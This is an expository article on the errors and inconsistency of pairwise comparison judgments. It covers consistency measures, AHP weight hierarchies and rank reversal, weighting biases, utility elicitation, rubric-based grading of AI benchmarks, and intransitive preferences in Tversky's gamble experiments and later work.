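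A judge who avoids large numbers gets a better score on most of these measures. If a reviewer's chain and direct judgment disagree by a factor of 4, the consistency ratio is 0.19, which fails. If the same reviewer reported only the square root of each ratio, the disagreement would shrink to a factor of 2 and the answers would pass, though they would be no more coherent. A measure by the decision theorist Jonathan Barzilai corrects for this by dividing the squared residuals by the sum of the squared log ratios, so compressing every ratio by the same power doesn't change the result.

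When the true values are known, we can test whether the residuals predict the actual error. Saaty used pairwise judgments of how far six cities are from Philadelphia, which had a consistency ratio of 0.08. The residuals imply a spread of about 0.52, so if the errors were independent, the ratio between two cities' distances would typically be off by a factor of 1.35. The actual typical error was a factor of 1.27. The worst error was for San Francisco and Montreal. San Francisco is 6.8 times as far from Philadelphia as Montreal is, but Saaty's scale made it only 4.3 times as far. This is one small example, and travellers have good information about distances between cities.

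### Loops longer than a triangle

Most of these measures check triangles, but a loop can be inconsistent even if every triangle is consistent. Suppose the reviewer arranges seven projects in a circle and compares each with the next two. Each project seems 10 percent better than the next one and 21 percent better than the one after that. Every triangle is consistent, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. But multiplying the seven single-step comparisons around the circle implies that the first project is 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, times as good as itself.

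The 14 comparisons form eight independent loops, consisting of the seven triangles and the circle. If the reviewer also compared two projects three places apart, new triangles would connect the pair in both directions around the circle, and no answer could make all of these triangles consistent.

Jiang and colleagues use a result called the Hodge decomposition to separate this kind of inconsistency from others. It divides any set of log ratios into three parts:

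- a part that fits a scale, which is the least squares solution;
- a part that is cyclic within triangles;
- a part that is consistent in every triangle but cyclic around longer loops, which they call harmonic.

The parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original log ratios. The circle of seven projects is entirely harmonic. Least squares rates all seven as equal, although the reviewer never judged any two equal. The estimated spread is only 0.2, so a check based on the size of the residuals would suggest a very careful reviewer. The problem is visible in the pattern of the residuals, which all point the same way around the circle.

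If the judge compares every pair, the harmonic part is always zero, so checking all the triangles is enough to detect any inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues argue that a nonzero harmonic part is unlikely when only a few pairs are missing. The risk is greater in sparse designs. The reviewer's original loop of four projects contains no triangles, so its inconsistency is entirely harmonic.

The decomposition also shows which parts of a ranking to trust. If most of the inconsistency is within triangles, Jiang and colleagues suggest distrusting the order of items that rank close together, such as the 27th, 28th and 29th, but trusting the order of items far apart, such as the 4th, 60th and 100th. They tried this on six films rated by Netflix customers, using the proportion of customers who preferred one film to another. The cyclic part made up 30 percent of the total sum of squares. The two most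 inconsistent triangles both contained the comparison between *Witness* and *October Sky*, and the order of these two films depended on the ranking method.

The cyclic share can be small even when the error is not. In the reviewer's original loop, the cyclic share is only 2 percent because the projects differ so much in value, yet the chain and the direct judgment of A and D disagree by a factor of two.

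### Errors that leave no trace

An error that belongs to an item, as in Moss's model, cancels in any chain that passes through that item, so it also cancels around any loop. If the reviewer overrates project B by a factor of three in every comparison and makes no other errors, the answers get a perfect score on every consistency check even though B's estimated value is three times too high.

More generally, let u_i be a log error that belongs to item i. If the log error in comparing i with j is u_i − u_j, the errors sum to zero around every loop, so no consistency check can detect them. These are also the only errors that change the least squares scale, because fitting leaves any other pattern of error entirely in the residuals. Inconsistency is therefore only indirect evidence of the scale's accuracy.

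If the errors in the comparisons are independent, a known share of their variance goes into the fitted scale, where consistency checks can't detect it, and the rest appears in the residuals. The residuals are then a useful clue to the size of the undetected error. The scale has n − 1 adjustable values, so its share is n − 1 divided by the number of comparisons. Comparing all pairs of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the undetected share is 2/n.

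| Design for 16 projects | Comparisons | Independent loops | Invisible share of error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line or star | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Ring | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Neighbours up to four places away | 54 | 39 | 28% |
| Two groups of eight, joined by one comparison | 57 | 42 | 26% |
| All pairs | 120 | 105 | 12.5% |

These shares are averages over all the comparisons in a design. For a single comparison, the invisible share equals the effective resistance between its two items. It is 100 percent for the comparison that joins the two groups of eight and 25 percent for each of the others.

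In the earlier example with all pairs of 16 projects, errors that belong to the projects raised the typical error from a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. These errors don't change the residuals, so a reviewer who relied on the residuals would still expect a factor of 1.4.

A reviewer who overstates every advantage by 10 percent creates a small inconsistency, because a chain of two comparisons from best to worst contains the bias twice and the direct comparison contains it once. When the reviewer compares all pairs of 16 projects, the fitted scale absorbs 71 percent of the squared bias, and consistency checks can detect only the rest. If the random error in each comparison has a spread of 0.9, even a test designed to find exactly this bias would get a signal only two-thirds as large as its noise.

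Saaty called consistency necessary but not sufficient for a good scale. It may not even be necessary, since averaging many noisy answers can produce an accurate scale. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) claims more cautiously that strong inconsistency suggests a problem but consistency does not show that the judge is rational. To find the errors that consistency checks miss, the foundation would need outside information, such as a few projects whose value it already knows or judgments from people who are unlikely to share the reviewer's mistakes.

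### Repairing inconsistent answers

When judgments fail a consistency check, the usual advice is to revise them. Rutka and Smarzewski say the expert should repair them or the organiser should exclude them. For incomplete sets of judgments, Saaty proposed asking again for the judgment furthest from the fitted scale, and repeating this until the index is acceptable.

Rechecking answers can help if only one is wrong. If a judge compares all pairs of n items and makes a single error, the residual for the wrong answer is n − 2 times as large as the next largest. With six items, it is four times as large, so the error is easy to find. With three items, all the residuals are the same size, so they don't show which answer is wrong. Koczkodaj and Szwarc give the example of three experts who each compare a different pair of three bars. The first finds that A is 3 times as long as B, the second that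 B is 2 times as long as C, and the third that A is 5 times as long as C. At least one of them is wrong, because the first two answers imply that A is 6 times as long as C, but nobody can tell from the numbers which one, and all three may be slightly off.

Changing the answers without new information cannot reliably make the scale more accurate. If the reviewer replaces every answer with the value from the least squares scale, the scale stays the same and the inconsistency disappears, along with the only evidence of how noisy the answers were. If the reviewer changes one answer to agree with the others, the result depends on which answer they choose. Saaty warned that improving consistency does not mean getting closer to the real answer. The revision could also remove a genuine cycle in the reviewer's preferences.

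One argument for reducing inconsistency is that the final ranking will then match the judge's opinions more closely. *On the Properties of the Priority Deriving Procedure in the Pairwise Comparisons* (Kułakowski, 2014) proves a version of this for Saaty's weights. If Koczkodaj's index is 0.5, the ratio between any two weights differs from the judge's answer by at most a factor of two, and if the index is 0.1, by at most a factor of 1.11. But these limits apply only to the gap between the weights and the judge's answers. The answers may be wrong, and a judge can narrow the gap by changing them.

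Excluding inconsistent sets of answers can be just as ineffective. Suppose a reviewer with a spread of 0.9 repeatedly judges all three pairs of three projects, and the foundation keeps only the sets that pass Saaty's threshold. It would discard about half the sets. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the size of the residuals is unrelated to the error in the scale. The ratio of A to C would typically be off by a factor of 2.1 whether or not a set passes.

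Exclusion works better when it separates steady reviewers from erratic ones, or when some answers contain slips. Suppose half of the reviewers are steady, with a spread of 0.3, and the other half have a spread of 0.9. Keeping only those who pass a consistency test on three projects would raise the share of steady reviewers from 50 to 66 percent. Using seven projects would raise it to about 96 percent. However, the test would also favour reviewers who work out their later answers from their earlier ones, because those reviewers always pass.

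Some methods prevent inconsistency from appearing. Sempere's sorting app left out the comparisons that could have produced a cycle. Saaty's analytic hierarchy process is restricted in a less obvious way. When a reviewer judges A to be 3 times B, the process automatically enters B as a third of A. A reviewer who favours whichever item comes first might have judged B to be half of A if shown B first, but the process doesn't collect that second judgment. Comparing some pairs in both orders would reveal this bias.

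## Multiplying weights down a hierarchy of criteria

Users of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) check consistency within one set of comparisons at a time. But a foundation that values projects on several criteria needs many sets, one for the criteria and another for the projects under each criterion. It then combines the weights from these sets, and the combined ranking can be wrong even if every set is perfectly consistent.

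### From judgments to a ranking

Suppose the reviewer must choose between two new applications, A and B. The reviewer judges that A's health benefits are 1.5 times B's, that B's research value is 2.33 times A's, and that health benefits are 3 times as important as research value. AHP turns each set of judgments into local weights, shares that add up to 1 within a branch. An element's global weight, or share of the whole, is the product of the local weights on the path down to it. An application's overall score is the sum of its global weights under all the criteria.

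| Application | Health benefits (weight 0.75) | Research value (weight 0.25) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.475 |

A's score is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525, so A wins. In a deeper hierarchy, the user repeats the multiplication at every level. In an example from Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), an objective has a weight of 0.70 and one of its attributes has a local weight of 0.50, so the attribute's global weight is 0.35. Saaty also proposed dividing resources in proportion to the final scores, in which case the size of an error matters even if the order is right.

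If the reviewer had judged health benefits to be only 1.5 times as important as research value, the criteria would have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and B would win by 0.52 to 0.48. The applications tie at a ratio of 2 to 1. A single top-level judgment that is off by a factor of two can therefore change which application wins. If the right ratio is 3 and the reviewer's judgments have a spread of 0.9, the judged ratio will fall below 2 about a third of the time.

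Translating words into numbers can cause an error of the same size. AHP users often answer in words, and Saaty's scale turns "moderately more important" into a ratio of 3. In *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies*, Hayashi (1999) describes the balanced scale, an alternative that spreads the possible weights more evenly and turns the same words into a ratio of 1.5. If the scores under each criterion stay the same, a reviewer who gave this answer would fund A on Saaty's scale and B on the balanced one.

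People don't seem to adjust their choice of words to the ratios that a scale assigns to them. In an experiment that Pöyhönen describes, participants chose "strongly more important" in 22 percent of answers when it meant a ratio of 5, and in 18 percent when it meant 2.33.

### Two ways to calculate local weights

One judgment determines both weights when there are only two items, but with more items the judgments usually conflict, and the user needs a rule for reconciling them. The geometric mean method multiplies an item's judged ratios to all n items, including a ratio of 1 to itself, and takes the nth root. When the judge has compared every pair, this gives the least squares scale.

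Saaty's eigenvector method, which also produces the λ in his consistency index, uses arithmetic averages instead. If item j has a weight of 0.2 and the judge rates item i at 3 times j, this comparison implies a weight of 0.6 for item i. Each item's own weight is proportional to the average of its implied weights:

λw_i = Σ a_ij w_j,

where a_ij is the judged ratio of i to j.

The two methods give identical weights for up to three items. In *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri cite a proof that for larger sets the weights differ only by an amount of order σ². This fits the small differences Williams and Crawford found for nearly consistent judgments.

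The choice of method can still change a close ranking. NASA had astronauts compare 20 features of a planned space station in pairs, saying only which feature was more important or that the two were equal. The analysts entered each preference as a ratio of 2. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, recalculated the weights for six of the features. With a ratio of 2, the eigenvector method ranked trash removal above a room table, by 0.163 to 0.162. With a ratio of 6 for the same preferences, it ranked the table first, by 0.147 to 0.137. The geometric mean method gave the two features equal weights with either ratio. Mazurek and Calvo prove that raising every judgment to the same positive power never changes the geometric mean method's ranking within a set.

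### How errors combine

A local weight is a share, so it is less sensitive to error than a ratio. In a two-element branch, a small error e in the log of the ratio changes the log of an element's weight w by (1 − w)e. If e has a spread of 0.9, the weight of 0.75 for health benefits is typically off by a factor of about 1.25, and the weight of 0.25 for research value by a factor of about 2.

If a branch has n equally important elements and the reviewer compares every pair, the log of each local weight has a variance of about

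(n − 1)σ²/n².

A global weight is a product of local weights, so its log is the sum of their logs. If the judgments in different sets are independent, the variances add down the branch:

Var(log global weight) = Var(log local weight at level 1) + Var(log local weight at level 2) + …

A hierarchy with four branches at each of three levels ends in 64 criteria. With σ = 0.9, each local weight has a spread of 0.39 and each global weight a spread of 0.39 × √3 = 0.68, so a global weight is typically off by a factor of 2. The hierarchy needs 21 sets of six comparisons, or 126 in total, whereas comparing all pairs of the 64 criteria would take 2,016.

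The reviewer could instead use a star design and compare one criterion with each of the other 63 twice, which also takes 126 judgments. The log ratio between two of those 63 would have a variance of σ². In the hierarchy, the variance is 1.25σ² for criteria in different top-level branches and 0.5σ² for criteria in the same lowest branch. If all judgments are equally noisy, the hierarchy loses little precision. But comparing the importance of health and research may well be harder, and so noisier, than comparing two similar criteria.

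The final step adds up scores, which lets some errors cancel. Let w be the weight of health benefits, and let s₁ and s₂ be A's scores on health and research. A small log error e in the ratio between the criteria changes A's overall score by

w(1 − w)(s₁ − s₂)e = 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.3 × e = 0.056e.

An error like this changes the score of every application that does better on one criterion than on the other. But if A had beaten B on both criteria, no error in the criterion weights could have made B win.

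An error in comparing the two applications' health benefits changes A's overall score by 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.4 × e = 0.18e, about three times as much. The top-level judgment becomes the largest source of error only when there are many judgments below it. Suppose the reviewer splits each criterion into 16 equally important sub-criteria, and A's true score is 0.6 on every health sub-criterion and 0.3 on every research one. Independent errors in the 16 comparisons then partly cancel, so their combined effect is a quarter as large.

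| Source of error | Typical effect on A's score, two criteria | Typical effect, 16 sub-criteria under each |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing A with B on health benefits | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Comparing A with B on research value | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Comparing health benefits with research value | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These are approximations for σ = 0.9. The top-level judgment contributes 8 percent of the variance in the first case and 59 percent in the second. A's score is only 0.025 above the halfway point, so B would win nearly half the time in the first case and a little over a third of the time in the second. Adding more sub-criteria would hardly help, because the top-level error would remain. Adding them also wouldn't help if the reviewer admires A's team and overrates A on every sub-criterion.

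### Simulated and systematic errors

Kazibudzki (2017), in *The quality of priority ratios estimation in relation to a selected prioritization*, simulated how errors pass through a whole hierarchy. The program drew true weights at random, calculated the true ranking, multiplied the judgments at both levels by random errors, rounded them to a fixed scale and calculated the ranking again. It then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical. With four alternatives, swapping two neighbours reduces it to 0.8.

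When the error factors ranged from 0.01 to 1.99, one distribution of errors gave an average correlation of 0.67 to 0.69, and the final weights were typically off by 44 to 45 percent. With another distribution, the average correlation was 0.79 to 0.81 and the weights were typically off by 29 to 30 percent. In a second simulation, most of the errors were much smaller, with a spread of about 0.45. The correlation rose to between 0.91 and 0.94, and the final weights were typically off by 6 to 16 percent. The choice between eigenvector and geometric mean changed the correlation by less than 0.015 in every case, so the size of the errors mattered far more than the method of calculating weights.

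Rounding alone can cause an error that no consistency check will detect. In one of Kazibudzki's examples, four items have true weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, and the judge knows every ratio exactly but must round it to Saaty's scale. The ratio of 1.4 between the first item and the next two becomes 1. The rounded judgments are perfectly consistent, but they give the first three items equal weights of 0.286. Asking the judge to make each comparison in both directions would restore the right order, because the reverse ratio of 0.71 rounds to 1/2.

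Simulations with random errors may also miss the main problem. In a ratio-estimation experiment by Bernasconi and colleagues, most of the inconsistency came from systematic distortion in how people turn perceived ratios into numbers, not from random error.

Distortion can do more harm in a hierarchy than in a chain. If a judge reports the square root of every ratio, the items in a chain are still ranked correctly. But if the foundation's reviewer did this at both levels, health benefits would get only 1.73 times the weight of research value, A's scores would be 0.55 and 0.40, and B would wrongly win by 0.506 to 0.494, even though the reviewer put every pair in the right order and each set of comparisons was consistent.

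One way to allow for such errors is to accept a range for each judgment. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews methods that check whether one option scores at least as well as another for every weighting within the ranges. If the reviewer is sure only that health benefits are between 1.5 and 6 times as important as research value, neither application passes this test.

The reviewer then needs a further rule, such as minimising the largest possible loss. A could score at most 0.04 points below B, while B could score up to 0.11 points below A, so the reviewer would choose A under this rule. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that different rules can lead to different choices, and that members of a group may argue for whichever rule selects the option they prefer.

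### Rank reversal

Suppose a third application, C, arrives. Its health benefits equal A's, but its research value is a tenth of A's, so nobody would choose C over A. The reviewer keeps all the earlier judgments and makes no errors in the new ones.

| Application | Health benefits (weight 0.75) | Research value (weight 0.25) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.291 | 0.354 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.680 | 0.357 |
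| C | 0.375 | 0.029 | 0.289 |

B now beats A. Belton and Gear described this effect, known as rank reversal, in 1983. It comes from normalization, the step that makes the scores under each criterion add up to 1. C takes a large share of the health scores and almost none of the research scores, so the gap between A and B shrinks by 38 percent on health but only 3 percent on research. For the order of A and B, this is equivalent to reducing the importance of health relative to research by a factor of 1.55, and a factor of 1.5 was enough to produce a tie. A second application like C would widen B's lead from 0.003 to 0.026.

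Mazurek and Calvo review the argument that followed. The critic James Dyer saw such reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option should not affect the preference between two others. Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. For example, a buyer might value a rare feature less after learning that many products have it. But the method produces the reversal whether or not the reviewer thinks C is informative. Hayashi also notes a lack of evidence that reversals in AHP match the ones people make when deciding for themselves.

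Saaty and Vargas also proposed the ideal mode, which divides the scores under each criterion by the best score instead of by their total. A then scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.86 and B scores 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, with or without C. But the order can still change if a new option scores best on some criterion. If an application with twice A's health benefits arrived, A's score would fall to 0.48 and B's to 0.50.

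A multiplicative version avoids both reversals. It raises each ratio between two applications to the power of the criterion's weight and multiplies the results. For A and B, this gives

1.5^0.75 × (0.3/0.7)^0.25 = 1.10,

so A is about 10 percent better, whatever other applications the foundation receives. Errors in comparing the applications are also easier to follow, because the log error of the result is simply the weighted sum of the individual log errors. The ranking still depends on the criterion weights, and B would win if the reviewer weighted health and research at 1.5 to 1. Multiplication also has a drawback of its own, since an application that scores zero on any criterion gets zero overall.

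### Bias from the shape of the tree

The reviewer's weights may also depend on how the foundation draws the hierarchy. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described by a total of three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. The bias was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

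One explanation is that people start with equal weights and then adjust them too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* is based on this conjecture. Suppose health benefits and research value are equally important, and the reviewer always moves halfway from equal weights to the correct ones. With two criteria, the reviewer correctly gives each a weight of 0.5. If the foundation splits research value into three parts and asks the reviewer to weight all four items together, each item starts at 0.25. Health benefits should get 0.5 but get only 0.375, so the total weight on research value rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

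Pöyhönen suggests that many such biases arise because people's numbers mainly reflect the rank order of the attributes, and because weights have to add up to 1. This would also explain why weighting one branch at a time produces a wider gap between the weights of the most and least important attributes than weighting all the attributes together. Suppose a judge always gives the most important item in a set twice the weight of the least important. If the judge weights all the attributes together, the largest weight is twice the smallest. In a hierarchy, multiplication can make it 4 times the smallest with two levels and 8 times with three.

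These effects vary between people. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, criticise earlier experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports a later experiment in which splitting an attribute raised its weight in some cases and lowered it in others. Correcting for the average bias could therefore make some people's weights worse. Pöyhönen recommends checking for bias during the exercise, for example by splitting an attribute and discussing any change in its weight with the person. Small experiments suggested that teaching people about the method reduces the biases, but Pöyhönen calls this evidence very preliminary.

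### Local questions with a few global ones

Judging one criterion to be 3 times as important as another leaves out how much of each is at stake. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who calls salary their most important goal when choosing a job but wouldn't take a worse job for an extra ten Finnish marks.

Additive utility models avoid this ambiguity by giving each attribute a fixed range. The utility of an outcome x is

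u(x) = Σ λ_i v_i(x_i),

where v_i runs from 0 for the worst level of attribute i to 1 for the best. The scaling constant λ_i is the utility gained by moving attribute i from its worst level to its best while everything else stays at a reference level. Since the endpoints are fixed, adding another option does not change the scores of the existing ones.

The local scores come from questions about one attribute at a time. For example, a customer renting a car might choose between a medium-sized car and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of their favourite size and a 40 percent chance of their least favourite. If they find the two equally attractive, the medium size scores 0.6. Local questions can't show how much size matters compared with price, so setting the scaling constants requires some questions about whole cars.

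The simple model fails if attributes interact, as when a customer wants a large boot only in a family car. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, use generalized additive independence (GAI), which adds up the utilities of small groups of attributes that may overlap. With three attributes, the model might be

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃).

A local score can be misleading here because the two groups share x₂. Suppose u₁ gives 10 points to one combination and 5 to another that differs only in x₂. Subtracting 5 points from the first and adding 5 to the second reverses their order. If u₂ changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction, every whole outcome keeps its utility, so the data would support either version equally well.

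Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by holding related attributes at reference levels while asking about a group. The remaining attributes then cannot affect the answer, so the customer can ignore them. With m groups, putting all the local scores on one scale takes 2m utilities of whole outcomes, or m if the reference outcome is also the worst. Their car-rental problem has 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. Its 13 groups contain 378 utility values, and putting them on one scale takes at most 26 answers about whole cars. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), they replace requests for exact probabilities with yes-or-no questions, including questions about whole outcomes.

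One test of local questions used simulated customers whose scaling constants were already known. When the program chose the questions expected to improve the decision most, 50 answers cut the loss from choosing the wrong car by at least half. With randomly chosen questions, 100 answers cut it by at most 20 percent. But the simulated customers never made mistakes. A real customer's error in a scaling constant would multiply every score in its group, just as an error in a criterion weight does in AHP.

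Hayashi also connects branches through concrete comparisons, but compares individual criteria from different branches. In one example, the answers put the first category at 2.0 to 4.4 times the importance of the second. The range is wide because the method calculates the totals from the comparisons within each branch, and the answers are not fully consistent. Comparing criteria across branches therefore avoids a vague question about the categories, but errors in the comparisons within each branch also affect the result.

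### Rubric trees for grading AI work

Developers now use similar hierarchies to grade AI systems. *PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. Each paper's rubric divides the task into smaller and smaller requirements, and the 20 rubrics together have 8,316 requirements at the lowest level. An AI judge marks each of these as passed or failed. The score at each higher level is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, with each weight set by the requirement's importance relative to the others in that group.

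With about 416 requirements per paper, random grading errors should largely cancel. If all the requirements had equal global weights and the judge made independent errors on 10 percent of them, the final score would typically be off by 1.5 percentage points. Errors in the weights could matter more. Suppose a rubric has two main branches, weighted 3 to 1, and a submission scores 60 percent on the first and 20 percent on the second. Its total is 50 percent, but weights of 1.5 to 1 would make it 44 percent.

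Errors can also cancel less than one would expect from the number of requirements. If two requirements split half of a rubric's weight equally and 50 split the other half, each of the two counts 25 times as much as each of the 50. Random errors then cancel only about as well as they would with eight equally weighted requirements, and a 10 percent error rate would typically shift the score by 11 points.

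Grading errors can bias scores even when the judge is equally likely to err on met and missed requirements. If a submission meets 20 percent of equally weighted requirements and the judge gets 10 percent of verdicts wrong, the submission loses an average of 2 percentage points for requirements it met and gains 8 for requirements it missed, so its expected score is 26 percent. A submission that deserves 80 percent would get 74 percent on average. The errors make good and bad work look more alike, regardless of the number of requirements.

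A rubric of this kind avoids the rank reversal in AHP because it grades each submission against fixed requirements rather than against other submissions. Its tree structure also means that a branch doesn't automatically gain weight when the author splits it into more parts. *HealthBench*, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, instead uses a flat list of criteria for each medical conversation. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Splitting a 5-point criterion in a flat list into three narrower criteria triples the points for that topic if each is still worth 5.

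## Intransitive judgments that are not noise

Almost every calculation of error so far has assumed that the items have true values, which judgments can get wrong. Some judges have no such values. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and give the same answers the next day. A chain still produces a result for such a judge, but the result depends on which comparisons the chain uses.

### Differences too small to notice

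In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce imagined a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them, but they still prefer the first cup to the last. Luce called this structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, each item has a value u, and the person prefers x to y only if

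u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is the smallest difference they notice. Preference is transitive under this rule, but indifference is not.

A chain of such judgments can hide a large difference. Suppose the foundation's reviewer doesn't notice advantages below 10 percent, and each of ten projects is worth 8 percent more than the next. The reviewer judges every neighbouring pair equal, so the nine-step chain implies that the first and last projects are equal, although the first is worth about twice as much. Each step has a log error of −0.077, and these errors add up like any other bias.

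A reviewer who is merely noisy, with a spread of 0.9, would pick the better of two neighbouring projects about 53 percent of the time, and nearly 900 answers would be enough to distinguish this from a coin toss. If the reviewer has a real threshold, no number of answers about neighbours will reveal the difference between them, and only a comparison between projects further apart can do so.

### Criteria applied in turn

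A threshold can produce a full cycle when there is more than one criterion. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer picks the higher-scoring applicant if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one.

| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
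|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z on experience, because the intelligence scores in each pair are only 3 points apart. Z beats X on intelligence, because their scores are 6 points apart. The employer has followed one rule without error, and the rule is a sensible response to noise in the test scores.

If the employer makes only two of the three comparisons and relies on transitivity for the third, the choice of pairs decides who gets the job. Comparing X with Y and Y with Z puts X first. Comparing Y with Z and Z with X puts Y first, and comparing Z with X and X with Y puts Z first. None of these chains contains a contradiction that would warn the employer.

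### Majorities of consistent voters

A panel can produce a cycle even if all its members are consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, which can also occur when a single reviewer uses three criteria. Adding members doesn't necessarily prevent cycles. If 300 members split equally between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 200 votes to 100. If every member's ranking is random, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6 percent with three members to almost 8.8 percent in a very large panel.

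These cycles arise because a vote records only which project each member prefers. If each member instead gives multiplicatively consistent ratio judgments, the geometric means of those ratios are consistent too, because every member's log ratios sum to zero around every loop.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky wanted to know whether individuals would reliably produce cycles. He used five gambles and showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in chance were hard to judge. He expected people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the chances were close, and the one with the better chance when they were far apart.

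| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value | How often one participant chose it over the next gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 | 75% |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 | 85% |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 | 80% |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 | 85% |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 | |

Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. He then asked them about every pair 20 times over five weeks. For six of the eight, the majority choices were intransitive, always in the direction he had predicted. One student explained that he chose the higher payoff when the difference between gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, the student said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

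The participant in the table preferred each gamble to the next, yet when choosing between a and e, chose e 85 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds along the chain multiply to 3 × 5.67 × 4 × 5.67, or 385 to 1 in favour of a over e. The odds from the direct comparison were almost 6 to 1 in favour of e.

### Preferences that change from moment to moment

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that data like these don't establish intransitive preferences. It describes an academic adviser who meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the three places A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her ranking is transitive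 every day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools the days.

This explanation can be tested. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three, so the frequencies of those preferences can add up to at most 2. The adviser's add up to exactly 2. For a cycle of five, the limit is 4. The frequencies for the participant in Tversky's table add up to 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 4.10, slightly above the limit. But with 20 answers per pair, this sum has a standard error of about 0.19, so changing preferences could easily have produced it. For someone who always followed Tversky's predicted rule, the sum would be 5.

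Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits for cycles of three together, which is sufficient for five gambles. Only one of Tversky's eight participants exceeded them by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two other sets, and again asked about each pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of answers, two exceeded the limits significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone could produce two or three. In simulations, the test detected about 77 percent of randomly chosen choice patterns that violated the limits, so it was reasonably sensitive.

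However, a person's answers can stay within the limits even when their preferences are intransitive. Suppose someone answers with a complete cycle on two days out of three, and with the reverse cycle on the third. They are intransitive every day, but their choice frequencies are the same as the adviser's. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, compares their approach with one that examines which answers a person gives together in the same block of questions. This second approach can distinguish the two cases.

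Whether the participant in the table had a fixed cycle or a changing ranking, the chain gives odds of 385 to 1 for a gamble that the participant usually rejected. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the ranking changes, asking all the questions on one occasion should give a coherent ranking for that occasion, but this won't remove a fixed cycle.

### Why a count of cycles is not enough

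The number of cycles is a poor measure of how intransitive a judge is. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine items numbered from 0 to 101 and two judges who prefer the higher number in every pair but one, so reversing one answer would make either judge transitive. The first judge prefers 0 to 2, which creates one circular triad, made up of items 0, 1 and 2. The second prefers 0 to 101, which creates 100 circular triads, one for each item in between.

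In the new experiment, the two significant sets of answers contained 29 and 46 circular triads out of a possible 100. Another set contained 55 and was compatible with changing but transitive preferences. Answering by coin toss would produce an average of 50. A high count can therefore come from indifference or from a ranking that keeps changing. But a firm cycle among three items may add only one circular triad each time the judge answers the questions.

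Choice frequencies can also be misleading. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone who always ranks three options x, y, z but chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time between neighbouring options and 25 percent of the time between x and z. This person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x with frequencies of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25. These add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2, even though the person's preferences are fixed and transitive.

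Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate mistakes from preferences. People who are nearly indifferent between two options make more mistakes and take longer to choose, so mistaken choices should tend to be slow. The researchers infer that a person prefers x to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. They applied this method to two earlier experiments with 60 and 30 participants. Among the loops in which they could infer every preference, an average of 19 percent in one experiment and 14 percent in the other were intransitive.

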